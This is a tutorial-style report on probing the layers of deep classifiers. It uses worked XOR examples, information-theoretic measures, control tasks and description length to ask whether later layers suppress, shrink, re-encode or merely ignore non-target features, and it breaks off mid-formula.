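# Decoding simple and complex features from the layers of deep classifiers, and how later layers suppress them

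## What does it mean for a feature to be decodable from a layer?

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the last layer gives a score for every class. The network also computes a lot of information that is not reflected in its output. For example, a network trained to name an object's colour may carry information about the object's shape through several layers before that information fades, or carry it to the end without using it. Researchers find out what information a layer holds by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from that layer's numbers alone. The results matter to engineers who want to reuse a trained network for a new task, and to anyone trying to explain why a network fails on unfamiliar inputs.

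The network is a composition of functions, f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₁(x))). The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes each layer as taking weighted sums of its inputs and then applying a nonlinear activation function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without some nonlinearity, the extra layers would add nothing, because a composition of linear functions is itself linear.

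The *representation* of an input at a layer is the vector of numbers, called activations, that the layer outputs for that input. The *penultimate layer* is the one just before the linear layer that computes the class scores. A *feature* is a property that can be written as a function of the input. For example, *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses generated images of single objects, each with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. If the network's task is to report colour, then colour is the *target feature*, and shape and texture are *non-target features*.

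Features also differ in how much computation it takes to extract them. Hermann and Lampinen measure a feature's difficulty by the least complex network that can compute it. This report calls a feature *simple* if it takes little computation, at minimum one linear step from the input, and *complex* if it takes several nonlinear steps. These terms have little to do with how easily people notice a feature.

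A standard probe takes the representation h, computes Wh + b, and converts the result into a probability for each value of the feature. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced this probe as a general tool. Training the probe changes only W and b, while the network stays fixed. A feature is *linearly decodable* from a layer when such a probe predicts it well above chance on held-out inputs.

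Whether a feature is decodable depends on more than the layer. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) propose that any claim of decodability should name the model, layer, feature and input distribution, and assert that a linear probe with some weights W and bias b keeps the expected error below a stated tolerance. In one case they describe, the choice of feature decided the result. Linear probes on a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello reached only 62–75% accuracy when classifying pieces as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one label into the other, but the conversion requires an exclusive-or, which a linear probe cannot compute.

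### A network with two bits

The exclusive-or (XOR) of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Scott Fahlman of Carnegie Mellon University maintained a collection of learning benchmarks, archived at ibiblio, that lists XOR as perhaps the simplest problem no linear classifier can solve. The problem is also small enough that we can follow a feature through every layer by hand.

Suppose the input is two bits, a and b, with all four pairs equally likely, and the network's task is to compute a XOR b. Layer 1, the penultimate layer, computes h₁ = max(0, a − b) and h₂ = max(0, b − a). Layer 2 computes the class score, h₁ + h₂.

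| a | b | a XOR b | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network is correct on every input. The non-target feature a is as simple as a feature can be, since it is one of the two input bits. At layer 1, the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give h₁ = h₂ = 0. They have different values of a, so any decoder, however powerful, must get one of them wrong. The other two inputs remain distinct, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. At layer 2, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) merge as well. Each value of h₁ + h₂ now occurs equally often with a = 0 and a = 1, so no decoder can do better than 50%.

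Conversely, XOR can be decoded linearly from layer 1 but not from the input. A linear rule on the input outputs 1 when w₁a + w₂b + c is positive. Getting (0, 1) and (1, 0) right requires w₂ + c > 0 and w₁ + c > 0, which sum to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0. Getting (0, 0) and (1, 1) right requires c ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0, which sum to w₁ + w₂ + 2c ≤ 0. No weights satisfy both, so a linear rule can get at most three of the four inputs right, for instance by outputting 1 when a + b exceeds one half. At layer 1, a threshold on h₁ + h₂ gets all four right.

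| | Input (a, b) | Layer 1 (h₁, h₂) | Layer 2 (h₁ + h₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy for a | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| Information about a | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| Best linear accuracy for a XOR b | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Information about a XOR b | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Information about the whole input | 2 bits | 1.5 bits | 1 bit |

Information here means mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is the uncertainty about Y in bits minus the average uncertainty that remains once X is known. Before looking at the network, a is equally likely to take either of its two values, so its uncertainty is one bit. Layer 1 determines a half the time and leaves both values equally likely the other half. The remaining uncertainty therefore averages 0.5 bits, and layer 1 has 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits of information about a.

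Two networks can agree on every output and still differ in which non-target features remain decodable. Hermann and Lampinen draw two hidden layers that both solve XOR: the one above, with a unit for each pair of differing bits, and another whose units compute a AND b and a OR b. The second layer merges (0, 1) with (1, 0) and keeps (0, 0) apart from (1, 1), so accuracy for a is again 75%. But a AND b, itself a simple feature, is perfectly decodable, whereas in the first network the best decoder for it does no better than always answering 0. Simple features allow less of this variation. According to *Representation biases* (2025), all the natural ways of representing a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation, while XOR has several that are not.

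### Information can only fall

In the second table the rows for information never rise from left to right. No choice of weights could make them rise. The *data processing inequality* states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). Layer 2 computes its output from layer 1 and nothing else, so a later layer cannot contain more information about the input than an earlier one. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, write this out for a whole network with input X, label Y and layers T₁ to Tₖ:

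H(X) ≥ I(X; T₁) ≥ I(X; T₂) ≥ … ≥ I(X; Tₖ)

I(X; Y) ≥ I(T₁; Y) ≥ I(T₂; Y) ≥ … ≥ I(Tₖ; Y)

The label in the lower chain could be any feature, target or not. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the information stays equal if a function is one-to-one, meaning that no two inputs share an output. The inequality covers everything a layer passes on, so a later measurement can be higher without contradicting it if some connections skip the layer or the probe receives only an average of the layer's activations.

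### Ease of reading can rise

In Alain and Bengio's experiments, linear probes predicted the class better from deeper layers, even though each layer has at most the information of the one before it. This is possible because layers can rearrange the information they receive into a form that is easier for a linear classifier to use. Training pushes the representation toward such a form because the network's last layer is itself a linear classifier. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the same photograph. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person can recognise the lion quickly only from the photograph.

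Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Fix a family V of permitted prediction rules. Let H_V(Y|X) be the smallest average log loss that any rule in V achieves when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y|∅) the smallest it achieves without X. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

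If V contains every possible rule, this is ordinary mutual information and the data processing inequality applies, but it need not apply for a restricted V. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message with a publicly known key. Unlimited computation could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. But a realistic predictor can use almost none of the information in the encrypted version, so decrypting the message creates usable information.

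The same thing happens on a small scale in the two-bit network. Let V be the set of linear probes that output a probability. At the input, XOR is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, and likewise for b, so the probe with the lowest log loss has zero weights and always outputs 50%. Usable information about XOR is therefore 0 bits at the input, although the ordinary information is 1 bit. (The 75% in the table is the best accuracy any linear threshold can reach, but a probe trained in the usual way would not find that threshold.) Usable information about XOR rises to 1 bit at layer 1 and stays there. For a, usable and ordinary information are equal at every layer, falling from 1 bit to 0.5 and then 0. So XOR only becomes easier to decode, while information about a is actually lost. In a large network, a fall in probe accuracy could mean either that information was lost or that the feature survives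 in a form that a linear probe misses.

A large network can make classes easier to decode without losing information. In *i-RevNet* (2018), Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon built an image classifier that can run backwards. Each block splits its activations into two halves and adds a learned function of one half to the other, so subtracting the same function undoes the step. They recovered ImageNet photographs from the last convolutional layer with a relative error of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. One version of the network matched the ImageNet error rate of a standard 50-layer ResNet, 24.7%, though with about seven times as many parameters. In a smaller version, linear classifiers fitted at successive depths to 100 of the classes improved steadily and ended slightly above the network's own 77% accuracy. Some of that improvement may be an artefact of the deeper classifiers having far more inputs. Jacobsen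 and colleagues averaged each channel over the image before fitting the classifiers, and the number of channels grows from 24 to 1,536 with depth. This does not affect the main result, that a network can classify natural photographs well without discarding information before its final stage.

Similarly, according to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), the representations of BERT, a pretrained language model, provably contain the same information about any task as the original sentence but are much more useful in practice.

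Linear decodability is a weak requirement. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated inputs that depend on two hidden numbers and tried to recover those numbers from networks of various widths. With about 100 units, a network with random weights already allowed near-perfect linear recovery, as good as a trained one. But the two numbers explained about 20% of the variation in the representation in wide random networks, compared with 99% after training with a strong penalty on large weights. A high probe score therefore shows that a feature is available to a linear classifier, but not whether it makes up most of the representation or a small part of it, or whether the network's output depends on it.

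### Suppressed, or only ignored?

In the two-bit network, a disappears because a − b cancels exactly when both bits are 1. If we change one weight by 1%, so that h₁ = max(0, a − 0.99b), the input (1, 1) gives h₁ = 0.01, while (0, 0) still gives 0. All four inputs are then distinct at layer 1, and a linear probe with a threshold at 0.005 recovers a with 100% accuracy. Yet this 0.01 difference hardly matters for any purpose that tolerates a little noise.

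This fragility underlies a dispute about what training does to irrelevant information. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks, with up to seven hidden layers, on 4,096 input patterns. They reported that after a short phase of fitting the labels, the networks spent most of training compressing their inputs, as I(X; T) fell. To estimate I(X; T), they sorted each activation into one of 30 bins, so 0 and 0.01 counted as the same value. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that in a deterministic network with an always-increasing activation function, such as theirs, the true mutual information cannot fluctuate during training, and that the binned estimate was tracking how tightly the representations cluster. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Saxe and colleagues later found no compression phase with ReLU networks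 on handwritten digits, but a 2019 study did find compression with ReLU when the inputs mixed relevant and irrelevant information.

The compression theory, along with the known tendency of networks to lose old skills when they learn new ones, suggested that training suppresses features a task doesn't require. But several groups had decoded features unrelated to the category from trained image classifiers. Hermann and Lampinen therefore asked, "Is task-irrelevant information suppressed, or just ignored?" If a network trained to name colours suppresses shape, then shape is harder to decode from a layer after training than from the same layer with random weights. If the network merely ignores shape, a probe can still recover it, but the output does not depend on it.

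## How is a feature tested for at every layer?

To find out whether training suppresses a feature, researchers measure how well a probe predicts it from each layer of the trained network and of an untrained copy. Fitting the probes is routine, but it is harder to decide what to compare their accuracies with, because a probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the layer and can also miss information that the layer contains.

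### The procedure

Suppose a network has learned to classify the objects in Hermann and Lampinen's images by colour, and we want to know which layers still contain information about their shape.

1. Freeze the network, so that fitting the probes cannot change its weights.
2. Collect images with known shapes, in which shape varies independently of colour and texture. Split them into training, validation and test images.
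3. Run every image through the network once and save each layer's activations. Fitting a probe takes many passes over the data, so this saves a lot of time. With a 50-layer ResNet, Alain and Bengio could process about 100 images a second through the network, but 6,000 a second from saved activations.
4. Turn each layer's activations into a vector of manageable length. A convolutional layer outputs a grid of numbers for each of its channels. One can flatten all the grids into a single long vector, average each channel over the image (pooling), or keep a fixed random subset of the numbers. Some early layers of the image classifier Inception v3 output a few million numbers per image, and a probe that used them all would take up several gigabytes.
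5. For each layer, fit a separate multinomial logistic regression that predicts shape.
6. Repeat the fit with different strengths of regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and keep the probe that does best on the validation images. Hermann and Lampinen combined six penalties with six learning rates, which makes 36 candidates per layer.
7. Measure the chosen probe's accuracy on the test images, which played no part in fitting or choosing it.
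8. Plot accuracy against depth.

If h is a layer's vector for one image, the probe assigns value k of the feature the probability

p(k | h) = exp(wₖ·h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·h + bⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the values. The weights wₖ are the rows of the matrix W. Fitting chooses W and b to minimise

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(zᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖²

where zᵢ is the true value for training image i. The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the probe gives true values a low probability. The second is the penalty, with strength λ. This problem is convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum. A low score at some layer is then not the fault of the optimiser, provided it ran for long enough. Probes with hidden layers come with no such guarantee.

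The test images matter because a linear probe with more inputs than training images can usually fit any labelling of those images, including a random one.

### Class labels become easier to read with depth

Language researchers also used classifiers similar to Alain and Bengio's probes. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reports that researchers had trained them on word vectors in 2015, and that several language research groups were applying them to whole networks at about the same time as Alain and Bengio.

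Alain and Bengio's main experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. After each of the network's 16 blocks, they pooled each channel and fitted a probe to predict the class. A probe on the input images was wrong 99% of the time.

| Blocks | Inputs to the probe | Error after first of these blocks | Error after last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 256 | 94% | 88% |
| 4–7 | 512 | 87% | 76% |
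| 8–13 | 1,024 | 77% | 51% |
| 14–16 | 2,048 | 41% | 31% |

The error falls at every block except the eighth, where it rises by one point. Deeper probes have more inputs, which could explain some of the improvement. But the error also falls within each row of the table, where the number of inputs is constant, including by 26 points in blocks 8 to 13. The error hardly changes the first two times the number of inputs doubles, then drops by 10 points when it last doubles.

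Inception v3 gave a similar result. Alain and Bengio kept 1,000 random activations at each of 17 places in the network, and the error again fell almost without interruption. They also used probes to find a fault in a 128-layer network they had built with a connection that skipped the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped layers.

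All these probes predicted the class, which is the target feature. Training rewards the network for making the class linearly decodable at the last layer, and earlier layers apparently make it more decodable step by step. This progress across layers has been observed but not proved. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known proofs that language models develop linear representations apply only to the last layer. Training does not reward the network for making a non-target feature linearly decodable. In the two-bit network above, the target became easier to decode with depth, while the input bit a became harder to decode.

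### Chance, random weights and width

The minimum baseline for a probe's accuracy is chance. With seven equally common shapes, guessing is right 14.3% of the time, with a sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points on 3,500 test images. If the values are not equally common, the baseline is the accuracy of always guessing the most common one. For example, if 90% of the photographs contain no dog, a dog probe that is right 90% of the time does no better than always answering "no dog". Some researchers also set an upper reference point by training a separate network to predict the feature directly from the input.

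A probe can beat chance even if the network learned nothing about the feature, because random layers preserve a lot of information. When Alain and Bengio probed a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the test error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers. Hermann and Lampinen found colour perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier. They also tested images of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. Probes on the same layer identified each of the two letters more than 60% of the time, when chance was 4.3%.

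Accuracy fell with depth in the fully connected layers that follow, even though the network was untrained. Hermann and Lampinen had made these layers narrow, with 95 units each for the letters and 29 each for the coloured shapes. The architecture alone can therefore make accuracy fall with depth, so the test for suppression compares each layer with the same layer in an untrained network.

That comparison is fair only if the regularisation is tuned separately for each probe. Kutluozen and colleagues probed DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, for the positions of people and animals in generated scenes. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in position that a probe explains. With a fixed penalty, the pretrained model scored 0.88 and a randomly initialised copy scored 0.33. Tuning the penalty by cross-validation raised the random copy's score to 0.66, so an untuned baseline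 would have greatly exaggerated what pretraining added. The random copy's useful directions had low variance, so the probe needed large weights to read them, and the fixed penalty had suppressed those weights.

A linear probe can recover features well even from wide random layers, so a wide layer can beat a narrow one without representing the feature any better. Reducing every layer to the same number of inputs removes this advantage but can introduce another bias, because larger layers are reduced more. In the Inception v3 experiment, the 1,000 activations used from each layer were a quarter of the smallest layer and about 0.2% of the largest.

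Pooling also favours some features over others. Averaging over the image, instead of using DINOv3's single summary vector, raised R² for the positions of the small animals from 0.87 to 0.91 but lowered it for the larger people from 0.89 to 0.77. If different layers call for different reductions, the shape of the curve may depend on the method, so it is worth checking with more than one.

### Could the probe have learned the feature by itself?

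A probe is a trained classifier, so its accuracy partly reflects its ability to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability with labels that no representation could have encoded in advance. They probed ELMo, a pretrained language model, for parts of speech, with 45 possible tags. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. To succeed, a probe has to recognise each word and remember its tag. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

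| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, much smaller | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task and more than 21 points higher on the random one. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

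Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, and that the probe uses a word's identity to guess its part of speech. If so, accuracy fell slightly because word identity faded, and the second layer may represent part of speech just as well. The same could happen with images if a probe for one feature relies on another that fades.

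Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe, but reading selectivity this way assumes that it measures the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights.

Pimentel and colleagues, who argue for strong probes, add that remembering words is a legitimate part of knowing a language, and that a measure that penalises memorisation will favour probes that memorise poorly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the remedy for probes that are too powerful.

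Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks from single words to whole inputs. Photographs, for example, don't recur in a dataset the way words do. With generated images, one could assign a random label to each of the 1,000 combinations of shape, texture and colour, and use it for all 100 renderings of that combination. Otherwise, researchers usually shuffle the labels. No probe can generalise from shuffled labels, so an above-chance score on held-out inputs points to a leak between the training and test data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies this check to networks trained on sequence tasks. On the parity task, probes trained on the real labels were at least 99.97% accurate, while those trained on shuffled labels averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% at every layer.

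A more careful shuffle of the labels can rule out a particular shortcut. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) separate a language model's hidden states that lead to success from those that do not. Success rates vary with a state's position in the text, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. Shuffling labels only among states at the same position preserves each position's success rate, so control probes trained on the shuffled labels can still use position. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat these controls, which shows that they used information beyond position.

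### Measuring in bits

Probe accuracy can't be used to rank layers or stages of training once it nears 100%. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) reports linear probes for 164 two-way distinctions in a language model. Their median accuracy was 65.3% before the model was trained and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint, so it could barely rise after that.

The probe's log loss can still change when its accuracy cannot, and it can be used to estimate what Xu and colleagues defined as usable information, or *V-information*. This is the smallest loss that the permitted probes V can reach without the representation, minus the smallest they can reach with it. For linear probes, the first loss is the entropy of the labels, and the probe's cross-entropy on held-out inputs estimates the second. Seven equally common shapes have an entropy of log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits, so if the probe's test loss is 1.30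 bits, the layer has about 1.51 bits of usable information about shape. The true value is never negative, because a probe can ignore the representation by setting its weights to zero, but an estimate can be negative if the probe overfits.

V-information can grow with depth, even though ordinary information cannot. To see why, let g be the best rule for predicting Y from layer 2. Anyone who has layer 1 can compute layer 2 from it and then apply g, so layer 1 allows predictions at least as good. This argument works only if V contains the combined rule, which it always does when V contains every rule, as it does for ordinary information. But if V contains only linear probes, the combined rule is generally nonlinear and falls outside V, so layer 2 may have more usable information than layer 1, or less.

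V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for suitably bounded linear predictors, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. One popular estimator of mutual information cannot return more than the logarithm of its batch size, even when the true value is higher. One score for the complexity of features is also based on V-information.

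Comparing two layers' totals can hide what each contributes. Suppose a feature has four equally likely values, which two bits encode, and one layer gives the first bit while another gives the second. Each has 1 bit of usable information, so subtracting one from the other gives zero. *Conditional probing* (2021) instead compares a probe that sees only a baseline B with one that sees both B and the layer:

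I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, h)

In the example this is 1 bit, which is what the second layer adds to the first.

### How much effort does the probe need?

Two probes can reach the same accuracy after very different amounts of learning. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, turn this effort into bits. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations of n inputs, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as short a message as possible. She sends the first small block without any probe, at a cost of log₂ K bits per label if there are K possible values. Both then fit the same probe to the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its predictions to encode the next block. They refit after every block, at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on. If the blocks end at inputs t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n, the total length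 is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

where i runs from 1 to S − 1 and pᵢ is the probe fitted to the first tᵢ labels. A label that the probe predicts with 90% confidence costs only 0.15 bits. The message is short if the probe becomes good after seeing few examples, and long if it needs most of the data.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's two tasks using a probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before the model takes context into account.

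| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Length, parts of speech | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0 the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags have a much longer description length. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. In a second set of experiments, accuracy on parts of speech at layer 1 was 97.8% for the trained model and 95.7% with random weights, while the description length was about 50% longer with random weights. Description length also ranked the layers more consistently. Accuracy ranked layer 1 above layer 2 with one random seed and below it with another, whereas description length ranked layer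 1 higher with all five seeds.

Selectivity and description length can disagree, however. Calculated from the accuracies in the table, selectivity is 5.6 points at layer 1 and 7.9 at layer 2, but description length is shorter, and so better, at layer 1. Accuracy on the real task is nearly the same at both layers, so layer 2 has higher selectivity almost entirely because its random tags are harder to learn. Description length is a more direct measure of how easily a probe can extract a feature, since it does not subtract the score on an unrelated task.

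### New combinations of features

These controls don't detect a probe that relies on a correlation in its own data. If most triangles are red in both the training and test images, a probe for shape can do well on both by reading colour. Making the features independent removes that shortcut. A stricter test holds out some feature values or combinations from training. Hermann and Lampinen split their data this way when training their networks, and the same split works for probes. For example, a network learning colour might see no squares, triangles or circles until validation.

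A probe can fail this test even when the representation is linear. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) studies *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Each feature adds its own direction to the activations, but the directions overlap, so a probe for one feature also responds to others. During training, the probe can learn to cancel the interference from features that usually occur together. In the paper's set-up, features 1 and 2 occur together in the training data, as do 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. A linear probe can classify the training pairs perfectly and still fail on the new pair.

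Changing the style of the images is another such test. Kutluozen and colleagues drew their scenes in two styles, underwater and Western, with the same layout of people and animals. The correlation between the true positions and those predicted from DINOv3 was 0.91 when they trained and tested the probe on the same style, and 0.65 when they tested it on the other style. With random weights, it fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The pretrained model kept its advantage across styles, but testing within only one style would have overstated how general the probe's directions were.

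### Weak or strong probes?

The usual argument for a linear probe is that it can do little work of its own, so its success says something about the representation. Belinkov quotes an early statement of the worry that a more complex probe might infer features "not actually used by the network". Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. If the purpose of probing is to measure how much information a representation h has about a feature Y, any probe q gives a lower bound:

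I(Y; h) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y|h)

Here H_q(Y|h) is the probe's expected cross-entropy. The gap between the two sides is the average divergence between the probe's probabilities and the true ones, so the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the feature or the probe learned the task, because a probe can learn to predict the feature only if the representation contains information about it.

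The argument is correct about mutual information, but Pimentel and colleagues point out that if a representation preserves the whole input, a perfect probe would score the same on it as on the raw input, and so would reveal nothing about the representation. In a reversible image classifier, such a probe would have the same accuracy for a given feature at every reversible layer. They concede that many researchers who prefer simple probes care about how easy a feature is to extract, and they call for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction. V-information and description length are two attempts to provide one.

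Strong probes are also hard to fit well. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with word vectors that ignore context. In theory BERT must have at least as much information about parts of speech, because each word's identity can be worked out from its BERT representation. Yet their estimates were lower for BERT in six of eleven languages, even though they trained 50 probes for each estimate and kept the best. They blame limited training data. In *Refit the Probe*, a nonlinear probe also sometimes scored below a linear one, for example 0.525 against 0.560 at one Transformer layer. A larger family of probes can match a smaller one in principle, but may not with the data available.

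Linear probes can miss many of the features a layer encodes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider a layer that encodes a million features, of which 100 are active at a time. According to the scaling results they cite, a nonlinear method can recover the features if the layer has about 920 dimensions, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical language model has around 4,000, which is enough for the nonlinear method but far too few for the linear one.

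A linear probe measures what the next linear step could extract from a layer, which matters to someone who wants to reuse the layer with a simple classifier on top. A strong probe tests whether the information is present in any form that the probe can learn to decode. Both are worth fitting, with the same data and controls, when a feature fades with depth. If only the linear probe's accuracy falls, the feature has become harder to extract. If both fall, the information may be gone, or it may survive in a form that neither probe learned to decode. Neither probe shows whether the network uses the feature, because testing that requires intervening on the representation.

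## If a feature is decodable early and not late, what has happened to it?

A linear probe might identify an object's shape almost perfectly from an early layer and do little better than guessing from a later one. The network may have discarded the shape in between, or the later layer may still contain it, either too faintly for the probe to detect or in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Each possibility needs its own test, and none of these tests shows whether the network's output depends on the feature.

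### Four fates of one bit

Take two random bits again, a and b, and a network that reports y = a XOR b. Suppose a later layer has already computed y. Four things could have happened to the non-target feature a:

- *Ignored*: the layer contains (y, a), and the output gives a zero weight.
- *Shrunk*: the layer contains (y, 0.01a).
- *Re-encoded*: the layer contains (y, b). These two numbers determine a, because a = y XOR b, but no straight line separates a = 0 from a = 1.
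- *Erased*: the layer contains only y.

| Fate of a | Best linear probe | Best decoder of any kind | Best decoder after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Shrunk | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Re-encoded | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Erased | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last column shows the results after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every activation. In the shrunk case, the two values of 0.01a lie 0.01 apart, so each is 0.005 from the best threshold. That distance is 0.05 standard deviations of the noise, so the chance that a value stays on the correct side of the threshold is Φ(0.05) ≈ 0.52, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the ignored and re-encoded cases, the values lie ten standard deviations apart, so the noise makes almost no difference.

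Shrinking, re-encoding or erasing a feature can lower a linear probe's accuracy, but ignoring it cannot. The probe reads the representation itself, while whether the network ignores a feature depends on how the output uses that representation. Steady accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

More than one of these things can happen to a real feature. Layer 1 of the two-bit network at the start of this report erased *a* for half of the inputs and kept it for the other half. A network can also shrink a feature and still depend on what remains.

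### Re-encoded or erased?

A nonlinear probe can distinguish these two cases. If the layer contains (y, b), a probe with two hidden units can compute max(0, y − b) + max(0, b − y), which equals a on every input. If the layer contains only y, no probe will do better than guessing.

A small text classifier, made as a puzzle for people learning interpretability, contains a clear case of re-encoding. Its input is a list of 384 numbers representing a short text, and its five layers produce a yes or no for each of eight features, such as whether the text mentions food, a colour or a country. It is more than 95% accurate on every feature. The table gives the AUC of probes on its second layer, which has 64 units. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random text with the feature higher than a random text without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

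| Feature | Linear probe, AUC | Nonlinear probe, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.487 | 0.987 |
| Food | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| The other six | 0.995 or more | 0.995 or more |

The layer encodes country as distance from zero along the food direction. Texts that mention food fall on the positive side and the rest on the negative side. On both sides, texts that mention a country lie closer to zero than those that don't. In a simplified picture, the four kinds of text sit at −2, −1, 1 and 2, with the country texts at −1 and 1. A single threshold on position gets at most three of the four right, as in the XOR example, but a threshold on the squared position gets all four right. In the real network, the squared position along the food direction predicts country with an AUC of 0.976.

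Food and country are almost exactly independent in the data, so the shared direction does not reflect a correlation between them. The best AND, OR or XOR of any two other features matched country 51.2% of the time, so country is not a simple combination of them either. The classifier's output for country is a linear readout of its last hidden layer, so the later layers must turn distance back into a direction. Anyone who used linear probes on only the second layer would have concluded that the network had lost country, even though it later outputs country correctly.

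This return also provides a general test of whether a layer has erased a feature. If a probe's accuracy falls at one layer and recovers at the next, the layer where it fell had not erased the feature, because erased information cannot come back in a network without skip connections.

The usual worry about complex probes is that the probe itself has "learned the task" (*Pareto Probing*, 2020). This worry mostly doesn't apply to the country example, because the successful rule is only the square of one projection.

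Failure is harder to interpret, because a probe's score only sets a lower limit on the information in a layer. A probe may fail because it had too few examples, which can be checked by refitting it on, for example, a quarter, half and all of the data. If accuracy is still rising when all the data is used, the low score is no evidence of erasure. If it has levelled off, erasure is more plausible, but a different kind of probe might still succeed. The only conclusive evidence is a pair of inputs that differ in the feature and produce exactly the same activations. Large networks rarely produce exact matches, so in practice "erased" usually means that no decoder anyone tried could recover the feature at the precision that matters.

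### Measuring how small a feature has become

A linear probe needs a weight 100 times as large to read 0.01a as to read a, so a strong penalty on large weights can hide the feature even without noise. Refitting the probe with a weaker penalty is a quick first check for whether the feature has shrunk.

A more direct check runs the regression backwards, from the feature to the activations. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing artificial neural networks*, call a model of this kind an *encoder* and an ordinary probe a *decoder*. A decoder can find a feature however little of the activity it accounts for, while an encoder measures how much it accounts for. If φ(x) is the representation of input x, with the average representation subtracted, and f(x) is the feature's value, also centred, the share of variance that the feature explains is

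R² = 1 − Σ‖φ(x) − W f(x)‖² / Σ‖φ(x)‖²

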